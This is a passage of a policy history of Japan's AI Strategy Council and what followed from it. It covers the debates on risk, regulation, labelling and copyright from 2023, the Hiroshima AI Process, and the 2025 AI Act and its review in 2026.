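The members divided tasks among developers, service providers and users instead of giving the officials' question about responsibility its own heading. This division sets out what each group should do before anything goes wrong, but not who should pay when, for example, a clinic relies on an AI tool that gives a wrong answer.

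None of the seven risks involves humans losing control of AI. In the main text, the members came closest to this idea in their general advice to keep track of future risks and prepare for unexpected situations. They mentioned its best-known expression that spring, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, only in an annex on foreign debates. There they noted that the institute, an American non-profit, had called in March for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that well-known AI researchers had signed the letter, but they did not discuss whether the signatories were right.

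The members also left the manipulation of emotions and people's dependence on machines off the list of seven risks, although one of them had raised both at that afternoon's meeting. The member said that AI that converses creates these among other problems, and that Japan's older guidelines stressed fairness, privacy and human supervision because they dealt with AI that recognises or predicts things.

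### Regulation, labels and transparency

The members agreed on using existing law first but differed on what should follow. Okada, who is easy to recognise in the minutes from his paper for the meeting, repeated the case made on 11 May for keeping hard law available. Before adopting any hard law, the government would have to decide, among other things, whether the problem belonged in a general statute or a special AI law, what counted as "high-risk" AI, and how to enforce the rule.

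By contrast, Yamaguchi, whose slides closely match another set of remarks, did not want to start from the premise of strong regulation. He said it would hold back legitimate uses without stopping illegitimate ones, which would move to places where they were harder to see. He preferred minimal rules, strict use of current law, industry self-regulation and a standing body that could respond quickly to new risks. He was willing to consider special treatment for disasters and elections, but only cautiously. The final text is compatible with both positions, since it warns against excessive regulation without excluding hard law.

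They also disagreed about "made with AI" labels on text and pictures. One member, probably Okada again, doubted that the government could enforce a duty to label, because fakes are hard to spot. The duty might only drive them underground, and human and artificial work would eventually become too mixed to tell apart. Yamaguchi wanted online platforms to develop detection tools, label content themselves and share the tools with fact-checkers and the press. This would not rely on the honesty of whoever made the fake, but it would still require detection that works. The members included detection research in the paper but left out a duty to label.

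Transparency was harder still because the word covers several demands. The same sceptical member thought publishing whole algorithms was unrealistic, since it would expose trade secrets and help people misuse the systems. Japan's law on digital platforms offered a milder model, requiring certain large companies to disclose the main factors behind their rankings, but the member was not sure that this would reveal much about an AI system. Yamaguchi wanted the council to decide what kind of society it was aiming for and work out from there how much companies should disclose. In the end, the members asked developers for active disclosure and suggested that the government consider pressing the main ones directly. They also mentioned outside certification and audits as possible models.

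### The copyright dispute

Japanese copyright law treats AI training separately from AI output. Under Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which parliament added in 2018, developers may generally copy works for data analysis without permission, provided the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in them. They may not copy more than they need or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The slide on copyright that officials discussed on 15 May lists copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis as an example of such harm.

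The ordinary test of infringement applies to AI output. If someone publishes or sells an AI-made picture that resembles an existing work and derives from it, the copyright owner can claim damages and have the use stopped, and the person may face criminal penalties. JST's report warned that a careless user could infringe copyright without knowing it. But copyright does not protect a style, so an illustrator has no claim merely because a model imitates theirs.

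In March 2023 the office of Taro Yamada, a member of the upper house, collected complaints from illustrators that companies were training image generators on their pictures without asking. Several were angry that the tools earned money while the artists got nothing. On 3 April, in an answer reproduced on taroyamada.jp (2024), Kishida acknowledged to an upper-house committee that the relationship between AI and copyright raised unresolved questions. In another Diet exchange on Yamada's site, a Cabinet Office official said that the government's work on AI strategies since 2019 had set no direction on copyright.

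The newspapers made the most detailed case for changing the law. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Opinion on the Use of News Content by Generative AI* (2023), issued on 17 May, called Article 30-4 extremely broad. It noted that EU law let copyright owners opt out of commercial use and that Britain's exception covered only research. It also argued that lawmakers in 2018 had been thinking mainly of Japanese search engines, and that the government had given no sign that AI might produce competing works. As a result, it said, copyright owners had seen no threat and the change had passed without much debate. The association wanted rules requiring developers to disclose whose news they had trained on, and it wanted the government to act before unauthorised use became established.

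The association had a commercial interest, since its members sold article data to AI developers. But those sales also gave it a good legal argument, because the officials' example of unreasonable harm was copying a database on sale for analysis. It is less clear that copying articles from an open news site harms the same market.

The council was more satisfied with the law. The member who doubted the labels thought the recent changes to copyright law were right in principle, though guidelines might be needed to prevent abuse. The member was also open to discussing a scheme to pay copyright owners, but not to introducing one immediately, because existing compensation schemes had problems. Another member thought the law already balanced innovation and creators' rights well. This member worried that people publishing on their own, without a company's lawyers, would wrongly accuse others of infringement,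 and that if Japanese developers held back out of consideration for creators, foreign companies would train on Japanese works and overtake Japan's industry.

The members left a payment scheme out of the Tentative Summary, although it was the idea closest to what the illustrators wanted. They asked the government to explain the current law carefully and to work with specialists on three questions: when an AI product counts as a copyrighted work, when using one infringes someone else's copyright, and when training unreasonably harms a copyright owner. Kazuo Yana, the deputy education minister, gave much the same reply at the meeting, saying that his ministry had creators' worries in mind. The government took up the same three questions in its intellectual-property plan in June.

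The newspapers' association again asked for a review of Article 30-4 at a government hearing in October 2023, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law. The manga artist Takahiro Ozawa said at the same hearing that generative AI brought manga more benefit than harm and could make it more diverse.

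## What followed from the agenda, June 2023 to December 2026

### The June documents

Kishida had said the council's work should inform two government documents, the Integrated Innovation Strategy and the annual economic policy, both due within weeks of the Tentative Summary. Digital Watch's *Japan’s draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* describes a draft of the strategy, in which the government promised to support generative AI, strengthen Japan's ability to develop it, and deal with copyright infringement, leaks of confidential information, false information and cyberattacks. These four problems were among the members' seven risks, but officials had also listed them in the issue paper before any member had spoken, so the overlap is weak evidence of the council's influence.

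The cabinet adopted the economic policy guidelines on 16 June. Their short passage on AI covered leading the G7 talks, dealing with risks, encouraging use, and expanding compute and data. The council's members had called expanding compute and data the government's most important job, though the economy ministry had planned to spend on compute before the council first met.

### Did the council feed the Hiroshima AI Process?

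In December 2023 Kishida thanked the members for giving the Hiroshima AI Process its "compass", according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. The members cannot have inspired the process itself, because the G7's digital ministers had agreed on a forum in April 2023, before the council existed. Komiya (2023) reported in *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week* that the G7 leaders then agreed to create the process at the Hiroshima summit, which ended five days before the members adopted the Tentative Summary.

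The members could still influence what Japan said in the talks. The G7 working group first met on 30 May to discuss intellectual property, disinformation and governance. Matsumoto, the communications minister, later told the council that Japan had outlined the Tentative Summary to the other governments at that meeting, as a foundation for the G7's discussions. Japan then sent them a questionnaire asking for their views on generative AI. On 26 June the council discussed Japan's draft answers, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

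The clearest link is between the agenda and the G7's principles for AI developers. On 4 August the members discussed what the G7's interim results should look like, and Murai said he would use their views to prepare a Japanese proposal. G7 ministers agreed on the outline of the principles on 7 September. The next day Murai told the members that the agreement was based on the Japanese proposal they had discussed, according to the minutes of the council's fifth meeting.

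Murai was thanking his advisers, so he may have given them too much credit. Officials were also working on the same questions. The AI Strategy Team discussed Japan's stance on 12 July, according to the Cabinet Office's *第 9 回 AI 戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023). The government withheld the members' comments of 4 August, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of the proposal came from the members. In September, however, one member said they had pressed for the G7 to involve people outside government and were delighted that the ministers' text included this.

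The members had less success on disinformation. According to the Cabinet Office's *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), one of them complained on 7 November that the finished principles for developers did not mention it. The member understood that the G7 had left the subject to separate joint projects, but did not think this justified omitting it from the principles.

The process produced a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In their statement of 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders (2023) told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year, which the ministers agreed on 1 December. In May 2024, Kishida launched a Friends Group for countries outside the G7 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session*). Since February 2025, companies have been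 able to report publicly on how they follow the code. The process was still part of Japan's AI strategy in June 2026, but it remains voluntary.

### Guidelines, safety, copyright and compute

On 26 June 2023 Takaichi proposed merging the communications and economy ministries' overlapping guidelines into one text for developers, providers and users. The members commented on two drafts. One member had asked for a concise document, but by December 2023 a member was worried about how companies would find their way around such a bulky one. The members approved version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024, by circulating papers instead of meeting.

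At the council's meeting on 21 December 2023, Kishida announced the AI Safety Institute, which studies how to test AI systems for safety. He pointed to similar bodies in Britain and the United States, so the model seems to have come from abroad rather than from the council's members. The institute opened in February 2024 under Akiko Murakami, a former IBM researcher, according to slides from the Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ 2025).

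The government explained existing copyright law, as the Tentative Summary had asked. About 9,000 people watched an official seminar in June 2023, and the Agency for Cultural Affairs later issued a general interpretation, a checklist and guidance. But the argument over payment came back. In September 2025 Sadoshima, whose agency represents manga artists, said a scheme to pay copyright owners was essential, an idea the council had left out two years before. By June 2026 officials were drafting a code of principles meant to combine transparency with payment.

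To expand access to compute, the economy ministry subsidised private suppliers and let the company Preferred Networks use part of AIST's computing facility for about two months from August 2023. In February 2024 it started GENIAC, a programme that helps developers of large models obtain compute and data, according to Tsuruoka. The council pressed for more compute. In the minutes of 4 August 2023, one member put the shortage at an order of magnitude, and another said that recruits from abroad asked how many graphics processors they would be able to use.

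### From guidelines to a statute

The guidelines did not specify what would happen if a company ignored them. In September 2023, before the first version was finished, one member asked what the state would do if a business failed to meet its responsibilities, and another asked who would check. In November, a member pointed out that the Japanese offices of foreign companies largely follow their head offices, and suggested that transparency might eventually need a law.

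The governing Liberal Democratic Party moved in the same direction, and its *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) called for soft law supplemented by the minimum necessary hard law. The council discussed a paper on AI legislation on 22 May 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024). On 19 July it set up the AI institutional study group (AI制度研究会) to work on the question, according to the Cabinet Office's *第10回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024). The council therefore had a much more direct part in Japan's AI Act than in the Hiroshima AI Process.

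Matsuo also chaired the study group. Its members included Yuka Kakinuma, from a national association of consumer advisers, so consumers had a representative there, which they had lacked on the council. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) shows that the two bodies met together for forty minutes on 2 August 2024.

Kishida told them that whether to legislate was still an open question, Jiji Press reported. He set out four principles: balance risk and innovation, keep the system flexible enough for a fast-changing technology, follow international guidelines, and make sure the government buys and uses AI properly.

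The two panels agreed on an interim report on 26 December 2024, by which time Shigeru Ishiba was prime minister. According to Jiji Press, they recommended a stronger centre of government for AI and a national strategy, both with a basis in law, and a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information. They wanted to limit regulation to problems that companies could not be expected to solve voluntarily. The panels met once more in February 2025, and the Diet passed the bill on 28 May.

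Most of the duties in Japan's AI Act fall on the government:

- The prime minister heads an AI Strategic Headquarters, and every cabinet minister is a member.
- The government must draw up a basic plan for AI and guidelines for developing and using it properly.
- It must study AI developments and investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and it can then give companies guidance and advice.

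Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government, but the Act has no penalties and does not require approval before a company releases a model.

The Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) records that a member of the council, probably Okada, defended this design at its last meeting. The member argued that new technology produces many cases whose legality is unclear, in which authorities with the power to punish have sometimes become too cautious to act. Without penalties, the member said, officials and companies could raise problems early and look into them without fear. The member thought this would help most with problems that involved several laws, or that people had so far had to settle in private lawsuits. The members also heard that a change in the law could take years and be out of date when it took effect.

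The argument works best for companies that value good relations with the government. A foreign developer with few staff in Japan has less to lose by ignoring advice, the problem the member raised in November 2023. The threat of a penalty can also change behaviour, even if no penalty is imposed.

Uncertainty also hurts businesses. At a meeting in June 2026, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka said that Japanese companies were holding back from AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, because nobody knew who would be responsible when one went wrong. Miho Naganuma of NEC called the question urgent for industry. They were asking for clarity about liability, not fines, but their complaint supports the point made on 11 May 2023 that well-chosen binding rules can help companies.

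### How the council ended

The council's fourteenth meeting, on 2 June 2025, was its last. Ishiba said the government would set up the headquarters and a new expert panel by the autumn, and asked the council's members to help with them. The government does not appear to have published a decision abolishing the council. Its work passed to bodies under the Act, which came fully into force on 1 September.

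The AI Strategic Headquarters first met on 12 September 2025, for twenty minutes. Ishiba asked for a basic plan with four aims: using AI, creating it, making it more trustworthy and working alongside it. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, Seiichiro Murakami, the communications minister, mentioned in passing warnings that humans might become unable to control AI. That risk was not in the issue paper or among the seven risks from the members.

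The council's successor, the Artificial Intelligence Strategy Expert Panel (人工知能戦略専門調査会), met on 19 September 2025 and elected Matsuo as its chair. Its legal basis is much clearer than the council's. A cabinet order provides for it, the prime minister appoints its members, and the draft decision creating it ties its work to the Act's articles on guidelines, investigations and the basic plan. The headquarters also created a separate committee of senior officials under the AI minister, which coordinates the ministries much as the AI Strategy Team had.

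### Takaichi's government and the review of the Act

Sanae Takaichi, who had attended the first meeting as science minister, became prime minister in October 2025. Two months later the Liberal Democratic Party urged her government to strengthen the AI Safety Institute so that leading developers around the world would ask it to evaluate their models before release. The proposal was milder than the pre-release approval a member had described to the council in May 2023, because developers would choose to be tested.

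By spring 2026 the main worry was AI-assisted cyberattacks. In May the government warned public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for faster attacks. Officials opened a draft of a second AI Basic Plan to public comment for five days in June and received about 9,000 responses. Fukuoka suspected that AI bots had written many of them. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the panel's meeting, Ema noted that citizens had raised human rights and the environment, and wanted the government to show it was willing to talk to them.

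The headquarters approved the draft plan on 10 July 2026. Takaichi promised heavy public and private investment in AI for particular industries and in "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines. According to the prime minister's office, she also said that the government would expand the AI Safety Institute, seek to host an AI summit soon, and review the AI Act so that the government could evaluate high-performance models itself.

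A working group under Matsuo's panel took up the review. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞) reported that on 11 November the group considered a draft that would require companies with AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures. The draft would also let the government demand reports, make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties.

A fuller outline followed a week later. It covered domestic and foreign providers of AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that, under the outline, the state would punish companies only for defying an order or a demand for a report.

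If the Diet passes such a law, Japan will have binding rules for the most capable AI. The proposal is close to what the member said on 11 May 2023, that binding rules should target grave harms such as threats to national security. It also partly addresses the objection about foreign developers, although the government would still have to enforce an order against a company with no assets in Japan. For now the proposal is only an outline, and the current Act allows the government only to investigate, guide and advise.

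Takaichi's cabinet created the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council (AI・デジタル改革推進会議) on 20 October 2026. It replaced a digital reform council dating from Kishida's time, while the AI Strategic Headquarters remained in place. Eight ministers fill its thirteen ministerial seats, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, and outside experts also take part.

The new council first met on 22 October for thirty minutes, in the same hall where the AI Strategy Council had held its first meeting. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, promised an interim summary by the end of December. The summary is to describe what government, industry and daily life should look like in 2030, set principles for reforming regulation, and speed up the use of AI. He said stronger AI governance would follow in the new year, according to remarks published by the prime minister's office.

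The first result was another expert panel, which met on 24 November. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that it would examine how far AI may do work legally reserved for licensed professionals, and who is responsible for a contract that an AI agent makes. Fukuoka and Naganuma had pressed the second question in June. The panel scheduled its next meeting for 3 December and aims to settle its basic approach by the end of the year.

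### AI use and the digital deficit

In May 2023 officials asked whether Japan was slow to adopt AI, and it still is in some of the sectors that most need workers. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026), a report on the expert panel's meeting of 26 October, puts the rate of generative AI use at 8.9 per cent in medicine, care and welfare and 12.4 per cent in logistics and transport. These figures are weak evidence of how much people use AI in offices or in their personal lives.

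Japan also remains far behind in investment. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, Masaya Mori, an executive at the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, told the expert panel in September 2025 that private investment in AI was about ten times as large in China as in Japan, and about a hundred times as large in the United States. The government now expects more than 100 trillion yen of public and private investment in AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040. In June 2026 Kawahara warned the panel that the sums planned for industry-specific AI could do little more than get projects started, since a single self-driving company might need several trillion yen over a decade.

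The digital deficit that Tanaka warned of grew by more than 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and Kitano expects AI to widen it further. He told the panel in June 2026 that AI services cost roughly ten times as much as conventional cloud services, which would send much more money abroad. He added that companies might adopt AI more slowly if it became expensive compared with wages. Easing the other worry of 2023, that hospitals and hauliers lagged in using AI, will therefore add to the deficit unless Japanese suppliers win more of the business.
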